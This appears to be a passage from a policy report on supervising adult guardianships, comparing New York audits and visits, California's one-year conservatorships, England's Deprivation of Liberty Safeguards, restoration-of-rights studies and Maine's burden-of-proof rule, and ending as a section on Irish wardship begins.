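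Auditors who compare a conservator's accounts with bank records are verifying the accounts as well as checking them, which should catch a guardian who invents expenses. Matching wards against death records would catch another abuse that ProPublica found, in which NYGS kept collecting fees from a man who had left the country and then died. But an audit would probably not have helped Zbiegniewicz, because NYGS took its $450 openly and did too little in return.

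Someone has to visit a ward's home to see its condition. In Davidson County, Tennessee, which includes Nashville, social services workers visit wards, read their medical records and interview their guardians and doctors. Visiting each of New York City's 17,411 wards once a year would cost about $2.6 million, assuming each visit took three hours, including travel and paperwork, at $50 an hour. That is roughly a sixth of what the Good Guardianship Act would have spent.

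Courts could spend even less by visiting only some wards of large guardianship companies. Suppose that 20 of a company's 400 wards live in dangerous conditions. An investigator who visits 40 wards chosen at random has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and after finding one can visit the company's other wards. Sampling works less well when the guardian is a relative. A daughter who neglects her mother has only one ward, so an investigator who visits a tenth of all wards each year would probably not see the mother for years.

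Visitors can also miss problems, because a guardian who knows the date can clean the apartment and a frightened ward may say that all is well. Unannounced visits and private conversations with the ward help.

### Unpaid relatives

One objection to closer supervision is that it may drive away relatives who serve for free. A daughter with a full-time job already must file accounts, a treatment plan and a recent professional statement each May. If New York requires more, she may decline to serve, and the court may instead appoint a company like NYGS for her mother. It is unclear how often this happens, but even a few such cases would matter in a state short of guardians.

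This is a good argument against longer forms. Some of the late accounts on Long Island may have come from relatives who found the existing forms too difficult. Asking them for more detail could leave more files empty, while a dishonest guardian can fill in a long form as easily as a short one.

The argument is much weaker against visits, because the court's investigator does most of the work. A visit might take an hour of the daughter's time, and she could use it to ask for help with her mother's benefits or care. New York could let relatives who manage small sums file a much shorter report, and have its examiners use the time saved to see the wards.

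Exempting relatives altogether would go too far, as the Nevada man who stole from his father shows. But a judge should treat a relative's late report differently from one by a company that charges hundreds of wards a monthly fee and can afford to file on time. If a daughter has fallen behind, a phone call offering help with the form may be enough, and removing her could do her mother more harm than the missing report.

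## Periodic review: orders that expire in California and England

New York's guardians report to the court every year, but no judge then has to decide whether the guardianship is still needed. Legislatures can require someone to make that decision in three ways.

Review on request means that the court reconsiders the guardianship when the ward or someone else asks. Scheduled review requires the court to reconsider it at set intervals, even if nobody asks. Expiry ends the order on a set date unless someone applies to renew it and proves the case again. The three differ most when nobody acts, which is common in a busy court, because only expiry then ends the guardianship.

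| | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request | The ward, or someone on the ward's side | The guardianship continues |
| Scheduled review | The court | The guardianship continues, though the court has broken a rule |
| Expiry | Whoever wants the guardianship to continue | The guardianship ends |

### California's one-year orders

California has two main kinds of conservatorship. Probate conservatorship is mostly for people with dementia, brain injuries or developmental disabilities. It continues until the ward dies or a court ends it; Britney Spears's lasted thirteen years. The court is supposed to review each order regularly, but the order stays in force if the review is late.

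The other kind comes from the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967 and lasts one year. It is for people who are "gravely disabled", which for decades meant that severe mental illness or chronic alcoholism left them unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. A conservator can often place them in a locked facility. Several shorter periods usually come first:

1. A hospital may hold the person for up to 72 hours for assessment.
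2. It may then keep the person for up to 14 days of intensive treatment.
3. In many counties, it may add another 30 days if the person is still gravely disabled.
4. A judge may appoint a temporary conservator, usually for up to 30 days, while the county investigates. This can last longer if the person demands a trial.

Each period ends automatically unless someone justifies the next one. The conservatorship also expires after a year. To renew it, the conservator must petition before then, with the opinions of two doctors or psychologists that the ward is still gravely disabled.

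The ward can demand a trial before a judge or jury at the start and at each renewal. In *Conservatorship of Roulet* (1979), the California Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and a unanimous jury, because a ward can lose as much liberty as a convicted criminal and suffer a similar stigma. The county therefore has to meet the criminal standard again every year. But the California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Conservatorship of J.S.* (2026) that a ward's lawyer can give up the jury.

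*Conservatorship of the Person and Estate of R.R.* (2026), from the California Court of Appeal, describes one of these hearings, on the renewal of R.R.'s conservatorship in Shasta County. R.R. was 67 and had schizophrenia. She told the judge that she hoped to rent a one-bedroom apartment in Silicon Valley for $800 or $900 a year. In tests given by a psychologist, she had followed medication instructions correctly in two of four trials and solved seven of ten everyday problems.

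The judge renewed the conservatorship but refused to let the conservator consent to routine medical care, which the psychologist thought R.R. could handle herself. Up-to-date evidence can lead a judge to narrow an order as well as end it.

R.R.'s old order had been due to end on 13 May 2025, but an emergency closed the court that day. She then refused to meet the psychologist, and the judge extended the order to 3 June. On appeal, she argued that the new one-year term should have started when the old one ran out. The appeal court disagreed and counted the year from the new appointment, so the delay put off her next renewal by three weeks.

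A conservatorship can also end without a hearing when the order expires. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Conservatorship of A.H.* (2025), A.H. was confined for more than ten months before a judge made a one-year order in January 2024. The county's public guardian did not ask to renew it, and the order lapsed. A probate conservatorship would have continued until somebody persuaded a judge to end it.

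### Waiting a year for a trial

E.A., a woman with schizoaffective disorder in Contra Costa County, agreed to a conservatorship in 2020 and to its renewal in 2021. On 2 December 2022, she objected to a second renewal and demanded a jury trial. California law requires the trial to start within 10 days of the demand, or up to 15 days later if the ward's lawyer asks for more time.

The California Court of Appeal's *Conservatorship of E.A.* (2024) describes a trial that was repeatedly postponed. On 3 January there was no free courtroom. Later that month the county's lawyer was ill, and in February and March the county was not ready. In July the only available judge was busy with another trial, and in August E.A.'s lawyer was in another trial. The county filed its next annual petition in September 2023, before the court had tried the previous one.

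E.A. stopped contesting the conservatorship in November, 362 days after her demand by the court's count. She accepted its renewal together with a move from a mental health rehabilitation centre to a less restrictive board-and-care home. A judge then retroactively approved everything the conservator had done in the year she had been trying to contest.

An exception to California's expiry rule allows this. A facility must release a ward who asks to leave when the order ends, unless the renewal proceedings are unfinished and a court orders the facility to keep the ward until they finish. The exception is reasonable for a delay like R.R.'s, but in a county without enough courtrooms it can extend a one-year order until a courtroom is free.

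Legislators had tried to prevent such delays. Since January 2023, failure to start a trial on time has been grounds for dismissing the petition. But in *Conservatorship of the Person of T.B.* (2024), which concerned a 171-day wait in the same county, the California Court of Appeal held that dismissal was optional.

In July 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled that the delay in E.A.'s case had violated due process. The delay had "effectively nullified" her right to be heard, according to the extracts in *Conservatorship of E.A.* (2026), a case summary by the law firm GMSR. But the court found the violation harmless, because nothing suggested that a prompt trial would have ended differently.

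This leaves a ward with little to gain from an appeal, since by then she has usually accepted the renewal or lost her challenge to it. At the Lectern's *Unlawful delay of conservatorship trial can be harmless* (2026) reported that four of the seven justices pointed to an earlier remedy, which is to ask a higher court to step in as soon as the trial judge refuses to act on the delay, without having to prove that the ward would have won.

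California's counties had opposed automatic dismissal in *Conservatorship of EA Amicus Brief* (2025), arguing that it could harm wards and the community, and that E.A. could have petitioned for a rehearing but never did. The first argument is a good one, because dismissing a case over a court's delay could release someone who can't find food or shelter. The second is weaker, because the ward has to prove at a rehearing that she is no longer gravely disabled, whereas the county has to prove at a renewal trial that she still is. Relying on rehearings would also have meant that E.A.'s case was reviewed only if she asked, instead of her order expiring unless it was renewed.

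### The wider criteria of Senate Bill 43

Senate Bill 43, signed in 2023, made more people eligible for these one-year orders. It added people who can't provide for their own safety or medical care, and people whose disability comes from a severe substance use disorder alone. Counties could wait until January 2026 to apply it, and many did.

Disability advocates expected California's expanded conservatorship law to lead to many more conservatorships. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, asked the state's 25 largest counties how many people were under one-year orders on the day before the law took effect locally and how many were under them when it asked. Nineteen answered, mostly with figures from September 2026. Numbers had fallen by 1 per cent in Santa Barbara County and risen by 2 per cent in Orange County. The total across the counties rose by 4 per cent, according to *California's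 Expanded Conservatorship Law Yields Modest Gains, Data Shows* (2026), Focal News' rewrite of the CalMatters story.

Three counties had used the law for a total of six people with only a substance use disorder. Focal News calls this a statewide figure, but it can cover only the counties that answered. Shasta County, which is too small to be in the sample, announced its own first case in the summer of 2026, according to Shasta Scout's *Shasta County conserves first client for severe substance use under SB 43* (2026).

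County officials partly blame the early time limits for the low number. People held in hospital for drug use can typically look after themselves again once the drugs wear off, so they no longer qualify for a conservatorship. Los Angeles County wrote more than 500 of the 72-hour holds for severe substance use in the first half of 2026, but such holds often don't lead to lasting treatment. Families see this as a failure of the law. As a safeguard, though, the sequence of holds is working as designed, because it stops a temporary condition from leading to a year's loss of rights.

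We can learn almost nothing from the figures about whether the one-year limit works, because they count the people under orders on two dates, not how many orders ended in between. If a county goes from 1,000 conservatorships to 1,040, 500 people may have left and 540 joined, or 50 may have left and 90 joined. Expiry would be ending far more orders in the first case, but both look like a 4 per cent rise. To judge the limit, we would need counties to report how many orders lapsed, how many renewals wards contested and how many of those contests the wards won.

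### Deprivation of liberty in England and Wales

In England and Wales, authorisations that expire cover a much larger group, mostly old people in care homes. The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards authorise a care home or hospital to keep an adult who lacks the capacity to agree to being there. They are not guardianship, because they give nobody a general power to decide for the person.

The Safeguards came about because of an autistic man known as HL, who could not consent to treatment. Doctors kept him in Bournewood Hospital informally, without any order he could challenge. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his right to liberty, and the Safeguards came into force in 2009.

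The home or hospital applies to the local council, or to the health board for a hospital in Wales. At least two assessors then establish whether:

- the person is 18 or over
- the person has a mental disorder
- the person lacks the capacity to decide whether to stay there for care
- detention is in the person's best interests, and is necessary and proportionate to prevent harm
- the Mental Health Act should apply instead
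- the authorisation would conflict with a valid refusal, such as one the person made in advance

If the person meets all the requirements, the council must authorise the detention. One assessor recommends how long it should last, and the council can't authorise it for longer than that or for more than 12 months. After that, the home has to apply again, and the council has to arrange new assessments or confirm that recent ones are still accurate.

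The council also appoints a representative, usually a relative or friend, who must stay in touch with the person. The representative can ask the council for a review or challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, which handles cases about adults who lack capacity. Legal aid for such a challenge is not means-tested. The council's authorisation has an expiry date, but a judge reviews it only if someone brings a case.

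### Cheshire West and the backlog

The Safeguards apply only if the person is deprived of liberty, and for the first five years it was unclear who met that condition. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court adopted what lawyers called the acid test, under which a person was deprived of liberty if staff kept them under continuous supervision and control and they were not free to leave. It made no difference whether they were happy or whether the arrangements were for their own good.

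This was a sensible way to protect people like HL, who may never try to leave, but it also covered a large share of care-home residents with dementia. Applications in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the next year, according to the Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026). By 2023–24 they had reached an estimated 332,455, according to official data reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards increase 11% in single year*.

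Councils must by law deal with a standard application within 21 days. Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise* found from NHS figures that councils met this limit for only 20 per cent of the standard applications they completed in 2021–22. The backlog passed 120,000 cases in 2022–23. At the 2023–24 rate of 323,870 completed applications a year, councils would need about four and a half months to clear a backlog of that size, even if no new applications arrived.

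Expiry adds to the queue, because each long-term resident needs a new authorisation at least once a year. If 300,000 people need authorisations and all of them stay where they are, a 12-month limit produces 300,000 applications a year, while a three-year limit would produce 100,000.

When an authorisation runs out before the council gets to the next application, the resident remains locked in and the detention becomes unlawful. The resident may have no home to return to, and staff can't put someone with advanced dementia out on the street. Expiry was supposed to put pressure on the people who wanted the detention to continue, but in England most of the delay is at the council, and the resident bears the consequences.

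### The Supreme Court's new test

On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. They held that the acid test was wrong and that the European court had never adopted it, and they treated the cost and delay it had caused as evidence against it. *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) estimates that about 400,000 people in England and Wales were living under arrangements that counted as a deprivation of liberty.

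Judges and care providers must now consider all the circumstances, including the nature, purpose and effects of the restrictions. Care arrangements are less likely to count as a deprivation of liberty than a prison sentence or detention under the Mental Health Act. Someone who lacks capacity may also be able to give valid consent by showing, in words or behaviour, that they understand enough about the arrangements and are content with them.

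The new test should shorten the queue, and there is a good argument for doing so. Assessors spent as much time on residents who liked where they lived as on those trying to get out, so the second group waited longer. But people who leave the scheme also lose the assessors, the representative and the expiry date. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026) reports that disability charities were alarmed.

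The main weakness is that the care home is the first to judge whether a resident is content. If it decides that she is and doesn't apply for an order, there is no expiry date to prompt a review, and there may be no independent check. A resident may seem content because she is sedated, depends on the staff, or has forgotten that she could live anywhere else.

The Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* (2026) describes one of the first cases under the new test, and the case shows what may replace expiry. AR is a 25-year-old man with autism and severe learning disabilities. Staff supervise him continuously, restrict his trips out and sometimes physically redirect him. The judge held that AR did not understand enough to consent, but that the restrictions were protective and did not deprive him of liberty.

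The judge also declined to set a review hearing and said anyone with a dispute could come back to court. AR's parents disagree with the council about how often they should see him, and the council offered to pay for an independent advocate for a year. A resident without relatives or an advocate might have nobody to request a review on their behalf.

The Department of Health and Social Care published guidance on the new definition on 15 June. By then it was unclear what should happen to existing authorisations for people who seem content. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026) raised the question of whether councils should end them or let them lapse. Letting them lapse is less work, but a final assessment would let someone independent check whether the resident really is content.

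In 2019, long before the ruling, Parliament passed an act to replace the Safeguards with a simpler scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards. From the second renewal onward, authorisations under the new scheme could last up to three years. The government postponed the scheme indefinitely in 2023 and said in October 2025 that it would consult on it again.

### A constitutional duty to review

In New York, a judge concluded that the US Constitution requires periodic review even if the legislature has not provided for it. *Matter of Mark C.H.* (2010) concerned an autistic man in a residential institution whose mother had died and left him a large trust. Her lawyer, a trustee, applied to become his guardian, but he had not been visiting Mark or spending the trust's money on him. After the court insisted, the trust paid for someone to manage Mark's care, and his life improved considerably.

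The lawyer had applied under Article 17-A, a New York law for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Unlike Article 81, it did not require guardians to report regularly on the ward's personal welfare, and it did not provide for periodic review. Judge Kristin Booth Glen reasoned that a state may restrict someone's liberty only while the justification lasts, so there must be a procedure for checking whether it still does. She also relied on the United Nations disability convention, which calls for regular review by an independent body. She read a duty of regular reporting and review into the law instead of striking it down.

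The argument seems right, and it applies to every guardianship of indefinite length. A right to ask for review would not have been enough, since Mark could hardly have petitioned the court himself. But Glen sat in a trial-level court, so her ruling did not bind other judges. It also left open how often a court must review a case and how thoroughly.

The Guardianship Bill of Rights Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, says that wards have a right to "an annual meaningful review" at which a lawyer represents their wishes, paid with public money if the ward can't pay. This statement is in the bill's findings, which don't bind courts. The bill would set up a 30-member council, including people under guardianship, to advise the health department on national standards.

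If there are 1.3 million wards and each yearly review takes a lawyer five hours, the reviews would require 6.5 million hours of legal work a year, or about 3,600 full-time lawyers. At $100 an hour, the lawyers would cost $650 million a year.

### How often and how thoroughly

A court that lacks the resources for a thorough review every year could hold a quick one annually or a thorough one less often. Suppose the court identifies one in five of the wards who no longer need a guardian in a quick review and nine in ten in a thorough one, and that wards recover at random times between reviews.

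With yearly reviews, a ward who recovers waits an average of six months for the next one. These quick reviews miss her recovery four times on average before one detects it, and each miss adds a year, so her average wait is 4½ years. With a thorough review every three years, she waits an average of 18 months for the next one, and misses add an average of four months, for a total of about 1 year and 10 months. Yearly reviews would have to detect at least 43 per cent of recovered wards to do as well.

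The calculation probably overstates the value of quick reviews because it treats each one as an independent attempt. A judge who reads the same guardian's report every year is likely to repeat the same mistake. Councils in England can also reuse earlier assessments that still seem accurate, which saves time but can carry an old error forward.

Yearly reviews can catch neglect sooner, an advantage the calculation leaves out. But a yearly visit to the ward's home would do that too, and the visitor could ask whether she wants the guardianship to end. The court could then hold a full hearing, with a lawyer, every three years, or sooner if she says yes or the visitor has doubts.

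The right interval also depends on the condition. Psychosis can improve within months, so California's one-year limit suits the people it covers. Someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to recover, and a full trial every year would be expensive and might frighten her. She still needs an occasional full review, because the original diagnosis may have been wrong or she may now have relatives who can help without a court order.

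The strongest objection to expiry is that it can remove protection from someone who needs it. Tony Pereyra, who had schizophrenia, lived independently for years on clozapine and then stopped taking it in 2024. In 2025 he attacked his parents, and Contra Costa County kept him in locked facilities for several months under a temporary conservatorship. His mother told CalMatters that she begged the county to force him to take medication, but that it released him without getting him back on clozapine. Police shot him dead during a crisis in February 2026.

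This is mainly his mother's account, and nobody can know whether a one-year order, which the county could have sought, would have saved him. A busy agency might also let an order lapse by accident, leaving the ward just as unprotected. California reduces this risk by having the court clerk notify the conservator, the ward and the facility at least 60 days before a one-year order ends. That gives the conservator time to collect evidence for renewal and the facility time to find the ward somewhere to live if there is no such evidence.

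## Restoring rights: a study of terminated guardianships in four American states

Most American guardianships have no expiry date, so wards who no longer need a guardian have to get a court to restore their rights. Little was known about which wards succeeded until 2017, when Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy published *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship*, a joint study by the American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The National Council on Disability, whose staff helped develop the study's recommendations, called it the only report of its kind.

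A judge can restore a ward's rights on any of three grounds, according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018). The ward may have regained the ability to make decisions, the ward may now have enough support to make them without a guardian, or new evidence may show that the ward doesn't meet the legal test for guardianship.

### The 275 cases

Only four states could supply data on restorations from their probate courts. Financial Advisor's *Adults Under Guardianship Should Have Chance To Regain Rights, ABA Says* lists them as Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky, and dates the cases from August 2012 to August 2015. Wood, Teaster and Cassidy found 275 cases. They excluded 84 from their calculations because these came from the files of public guardians, whose wards tend to have little money and no relative serving as guardian. Their percentages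 therefore seem to be based on the other 191.

Four in five of the wards were under 60, and only a few had dementia. About a third had a guardian because of mental illness and a fifth because of an intellectual disability. Most lived in their own home or with family, and 70 per cent had less than $50,000. The guardian was a relative in 68 per cent of cases and a private professional in 24 per cent.

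Guardians filed 40 per cent of the petitions, and wards filed almost as many. Hardly anyone opposed them, which presumably explains how about 42 per cent of the wards won without a lawyer. Judges typically had a clinician's report and their own impression of the ward in court, and sometimes accounts from relatives, friends or support workers.

In the typical case, a 40-year-old regained every right on the first attempt, after two to five years under guardianship. Financial Advisor reported that courts returned all financial powers nearly 70 per cent of the time.

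### The wards who never asked

The four-state files can't show a success rate because they exclude petitions that judges denied. North Carolina, however, reported the outcomes of 223 cases from 2010 to 2015, and about three-quarters succeeded.

But very few wards seem to have petitioned. If 223 was the total for the whole state, about 37 petitions were filed each year. North Carolina had roughly 7.5 million adults at the time. Even at the lowest rate that Uekert and Van Duizend found in 2011, 362 guardianships per 100,000 adults, it would have had about 27,000 wards, so fewer than one in 700 petitioned each year.

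Many of the others, such as people with advanced dementia, would have had no case, but we can't tell from the success rate how many had one. Imagine a state in which 1,000 wards no longer need a guardian. If 40 of them petition and 30 win, the success rate is 75 per cent, and 970 people remain under guardianships they don't need. If 800 petition and 600 win, the rate is still 75 per cent, but only 400 remain.

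The wards who ask to have their rights restored are probably the ones with the best chance of success. In the four-state files, their guardians usually agreed or at least didn't object.

### What stops them

Some wards don't know that they can ask a court to end their guardianship. Britney Spears testified that she hadn't known, although she had a lawyer for thirteen years. The Uniform Act requires that the ward receive notice of this right within 14 days of the guardian's appointment, but wards are often most ill then and may have forgotten the notice three years later. In Texas, a doctor's certificate must state whether the person could improve and when they should be reevaluated, but the date only helps if someone checks the file.

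Twenty states accept informal requests, such as a handwritten note to the judge. Wood, Teaster and Cassidy found several requests of this kind that had worked, but some of the experts they consulted feared that courts ignore others. A count of petitions would not include any notes that clerks ignored.

A ward who knows about the right may have no money or lawyer to pursue it. In 2018, only twelve states guaranteed a court-appointed lawyer to a ward seeking restoration. Elsewhere, the ward has to find one while somebody else controls the ward's money. Lawyers may also hesitate to take on a client whom a court has found unable to make a contract, the same difficulty that kept Adam Streisand out of Spears's first hearing.

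Wards in the study rarely received free legal help, though it exists. Every state has a federally funded agency that provides legal help to disabled people. In a 2017 survey, 84 per cent of the 50 agencies that replied said they represented people in guardianship cases or could do so. None of these agencies appeared in the case files from the four states.

Courts often reappoint the lawyer from the original case, who is unlikely to argue that the original decision was wrong. A lawyer from one of the disability agencies described a case in which the court effectively made the original lawyer her co-counsel. He then testified that their client still needed a guardian, and the client's estate paid him. The client still won after several hearings.

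Some states also restrict how often a ward can petition for restoration. Seventeen require or allow courts to block petitions for a set period of up to a year, and a few others impose a six-month wait after a failed petition. These limits protect wards from spending their savings on hopeless petitions, sometimes at the urging of people who want to exploit them. But a ward who petitions before collecting good evidence may have to wait months to try again.

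A guardian may also oppose the petition and charge the ward for the legal fees. In several cases in the study, courts ordered the ward's estate to pay the guardian's lawyer. At $350 an hour, which some probate lawyers charge, 40 hours of work would cost $14,000, more than a quarter of a $50,000 estate. The ward might have to pay for their own lawyer too.

After a Colorado appeal court allowed guardians to bill wards for the cost of opposing their petitions to end guardianship, the state's legislature barred guardians from opposing or interfering with these petitions. The ban seems to go too far. A guardian may know that a new friend who wants the ward's savings is behind the petition, and the judge needs to hear about it. A better rule would let guardians give evidence but require the court's permission before they spend the ward's money on a lawyer.

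In the study, 33 per cent of petitions succeeded when the guardian opposed them and 50 per cent when the guardian supported them. These figures presumably come from its review of 57 published court decisions, since the trial-court files contained only successful petitions. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, and guardians probably object more often when the ward is more impaired. The National Guardianship Association, a professional body, tells guardians to seek to end or narrow the order if the ward wants to challenge it. This appears to apply even when the guardian disagrees with the ward.

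A ward may have to prove an ability that he or she isn't allowed to use, and this is the hardest obstacle to remove by legislation. Someone whose guardian pays all the bills can't show the judge a record of paying them. One woman told the National Council on Disability that she had to prove for six months that she could budget, and that it took three years to get her rights back.

Courts can also hold wards to a higher standard than other people. A woman with an intellectual disability and diabetes testified that she understood the risk of eating sweets, but a court-appointed doctor concluded that she still needed a guardian because she might not keep to her diet. Many other diabetics understand the risk and eat sweets anyway without being placed under guardianship.

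### When a ward is doing well

A ward who takes her medicine, sees her doctor and has no debts may tell the judge that she clearly doesn't need a guardian, while her guardian may argue that she is doing well because she has one.

The guardian may be right, so a good year under guardianship is weak evidence of recovery. As an invented example, suppose that half of the wards who petition could now manage alone. With a competent guardian, 90 per cent of those who could manage alone have a good year, as do 80 per cent of those who could not. A good year then raises the chance that a ward could manage alone from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent (45 ÷ 85).

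The judge would learn more by letting her handle her own bills for six months. If 90 per cent of people who can manage their bills succeed in such a trial, but only 20 per cent of those who can't, success raises the chance that she can manage from 50 per cent to 82 per cent (45 ÷ 55). A court can therefore return one power at a time, starting with one whose misuse would do little harm. It should set an end date and define failure beforehand, or the trial may continue indefinitely.

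If there is no time for a trial, the judge can ask what the guardian did in the past year. If the guardian stopped two payments to a fraudster, the ward probably still needs someone with that power. But if a support worker drives her to the doctor and a pharmacist fills her pill box, that help could continue without a guardian. Cases in Virginia, New York and Iowa support ending a guardianship on this basis, even if the ward still meets the state's definition of incapacity.

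When a ward is doing badly, the cause is also ambiguous. The National Council on Disability cites studies suggesting that losing the right to make decisions can damage people's health and abilities. A ward who shouts at staff may be ill, or may be angry about where they live, as Minnie Monoff was angry about her guardianship.

### The rule in Maine and Washington

The Uniform Act makes it easier to start a restoration case and harder for a guardian to win one by default. The Maine Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult* and the Washington State Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult* enact the rule in almost identical words:

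1. The court must hold a hearing if it receives a petition, a message or a guardian's report that gives good reason to think the guardianship should end or change. It must also hold one if it decides that a hearing would be in the ward's best interest. The message can come from the ward, the guardian or anyone interested in the ward's welfare, and need not take any particular form.
2. The ward's side must present *prima facie* evidence, meaning enough evidence to justify ending the guardianship if nobody answers it.
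3. The court must then end the guardianship unless someone proves that the ward still meets the test for appointing a guardian.

The judge may refuse a hearing if someone filed a petition in the previous six months based on much the same facts. In both states, the ward can choose a lawyer. Maine's section also requires the court to appoint one for a ward who has none, under the same conditions as at the first hearing, while Washington's has no such clause.

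When Wood and her colleagues compared state laws, only two states shifted the burden of proof as the Act does. Seven required proof that restoration was more likely than not to be justified, and eight required clear and convincing evidence. In 34 jurisdictions, no statute set the standard of proof a petitioner had to meet.

Judges don't always apply the rule correctly. Maine already had an earlier version of it when a probate judge refused to end the guardianship of a man known as L. because he had "failed to prove by clear and convincing evidence" that he no longer needed it. The law put that burden on whoever opposed ending the guardianship. The state agency opposing L. conceded the mistake, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court sent the case back (*In re Adult Guardianship of L*, 2020). A ward without a lawyer might never have appealed.

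Guardians can still win under this rule. In the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Adult Guardianship and Conservatorship of R* (2026), a man with moderate vascular dementia wanted to leave his assisted living facility. He had had several strokes but didn't believe he had ever had one. He had sent money to a woman he had never met, and he planned to drive to Michigan to find her, though he had no car or licence. The court upheld the guardianship on clear and convincing evidence.

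R. ended up with fewer rights than before he petitioned, because his guardian, a state agency, also asked to control his money and the judge agreed. His lawyer had apparently not realised until the second day of the hearing that nobody had done a psychological evaluation. In R.'s case, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court gave wards a right to effective counsel, but held that a ward who relies on it must show both that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that it affected the outcome. R. could not show this. His regular medical providers had described his limitations in detail, so the result was probably right, but in a closer case a ward would struggle to prove what a missing evaluation would have shown.

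### One ward under two rules

Daniel, a hypothetical ward, is 41 and has bipolar disorder. Three years ago he stopped taking his medicine, barely ate and lost his apartment, and a court made his sister his guardian. He has been well for two years. His support worker says he shops, cooks and takes his pills from a box that his sister fills each week. Daniel can explain what each pill is for and whom he would call if he stopped sleeping. His sister is afraid he will relapse. The only medical report is from the first hearing.

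In Maine, Daniel can start the process with a letter to the judge. His own testimony and the support worker's should be enough for a *prima facie* case. His sister must then prove that he can't look after himself even with support, and that nothing less restrictive would work. An old report is weak evidence of how he is now, and a pharmacist could fill his pill box, which would be less restrictive than guardianship. Unless she obtains a new evaluation that supports her, the guardianship should end.

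In a state that requires Daniel to prove his case by clear and convincing evidence, the guardianship continues if the judge is unsure. He would probably lose there, because he has no recent evaluation, may not be able to pay for one, and has had no chance to show that he would fill the box himself.

The rule matters most when the judge is unsure. In the table, "clear and convincing" is assumed to mean a probability of at least 75 per cent.

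| Chance, in the judge's view, that Daniel can manage without a guardian | Sister must prove need by clear and convincing evidence | Daniel must prove that restoration is more likely than not justified | Daniel must prove his case by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| 60% | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| 40% | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| 20% | Continues | Continues | Continues |

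The third row is the difficult one for supporters of the Act, because the judge ends a guardianship that Daniel probably still needs. A relapse could cost him his home or his life. But the law accepts the same risk at the first hearing. His sister can also produce evidence more easily, since she knows his medical history and can arrange an evaluation. If he relapses, she can petition again, though perhaps not quickly enough.

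### Joshua Strong

Joshua Strong, an autistic man from Damariscotta, was the first person in Maine to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. *He's 42, autistic* (Russell, 2019) describes how he did it. Strong's father, a lawyer, became his guardian and conservator after petitioning in 2002, when Strong was 25. His mother had worried about what would happen to him when she died.

Strong had once needed care around the clock, sometimes from two people. By 2011 he was working up to 20 hours a week and paying his own rent. The manager of his support programme told the court that he no longer needed a conservator, and in July 2012 a judge gave him back control of his money. He then had almost six years to show that he could manage it, which made his later case much easier to prove than Daniel's.

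Strong's father told the court in 2014 that his son took his medicine without supervision and lived on his own, with 30 hours of daytime support a week, but the court did not hold a hearing. Under the law that took effect in 2019, a guardian's report like this can require the court to hold one. Had that law applied in 2014, Strong might have regained his remaining rights years earlier.

He finally did so on 6 June 2018, about a month after the petition. A lawyer from Disability Rights Maine represented him, and his father supported him. The Portland Press Herald wrote that his father filed the petition, but Russell describes it as Strong's own. The judge noted that Strong was using supported decision-making "and is therefore no longer incapacitated". People disagree about how far supported decision-making can replace guardianship.

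Little changed in Strong's daily life. He kept his apartment, his jobs and his support workers, and still called his father every night. "I guess I'm not asking for permission as much," he told Russell. The help that kept him safe did not depend on his father's legal power, which supports the judge's decision. But Strong had a willing guardian, an advocacy lawyer and years of evidence. The head of the agency that supported him wondered how people who can't speak up for themselves as well would fare.

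### What the 2021 summit proposed

The National Guardianship Network's *Fourth National Guardianship Summit* (2022) sets out 22 recommendations that delegates approved in May 2021. The delegates wanted courts to accept informal requests for restoration of rights, provide a lawyer at public expense if the ward can't pay, and tell wards every year that they can seek restoration. Guardians would have to learn how restoration works and could not interfere with it. The delegates also called for a judge to see each ward in person every year, and for the ward's first lawyer to stay on after the guardian is appointed.

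A yearly letter is cheap and would fix the main weakness of a notice sent only at the start. Keeping the first lawyer would spare the ward the search for another, though a lawyer who thought the original order was right may not be the best person to challenge it.

The delegates were less consistent about the burden of proof. They urged states to adopt the Uniform Act, but also said that whoever seeks restoration should have to show that it is more likely than not justified. That would be an improvement in the eight states that demanded clear and convincing evidence, but it would make restoration harder in Maine, because Daniel would then lose in the third row of the table.

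They also asked courts to review every existing plenary order, with a presumption against continuing it. If 84 per cent of the country's estimated 1.3 million guardianships are plenary, as in the District of Columbia study, courts would have to carry out about 1.1 million reviews and could easily end up with a backlog like England's. Courts could start with wards under 60 who have a mental illness or an intellectual disability, since they most often regained their rights in the four-state study.

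No later study seems able to replace that one. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for civil legal aid, has started a project to track guardianship filings and decisions. Its list of questions that still need data includes how guardianships end and how often courts change or terminate them. Court records alone won't identify the wards who could manage without a guardian but never asked a court to end the guardianship. To find them, researchers would need to visit a random sample of wards and assess what they can do.

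## Ending guardianship by statute: Ireland's discharge of its wards

Ireland's parliament voted to end the country's system of adult guardianship, known as wardship, and ordered the High Court to reassess every ward within three years. In the United States, wards usually regain their rights case by case, after someone asks a court to restore them.

### Wardship under the 1871 Act

Under the Lunacy Regulation (Ireland) Act 1871, the High Court could make an adult a ward if it found the person "of unsound mind" and unable to manage their affairs. The court then took charge of both the ward's money and personal decisions. It appointed someone, usually a relative, to handle daily matters. Irish law calls this appointee the ward's "committee", even if it is only one person. If no relative was suitable, the court could appoint the General Solicitor, a public official.

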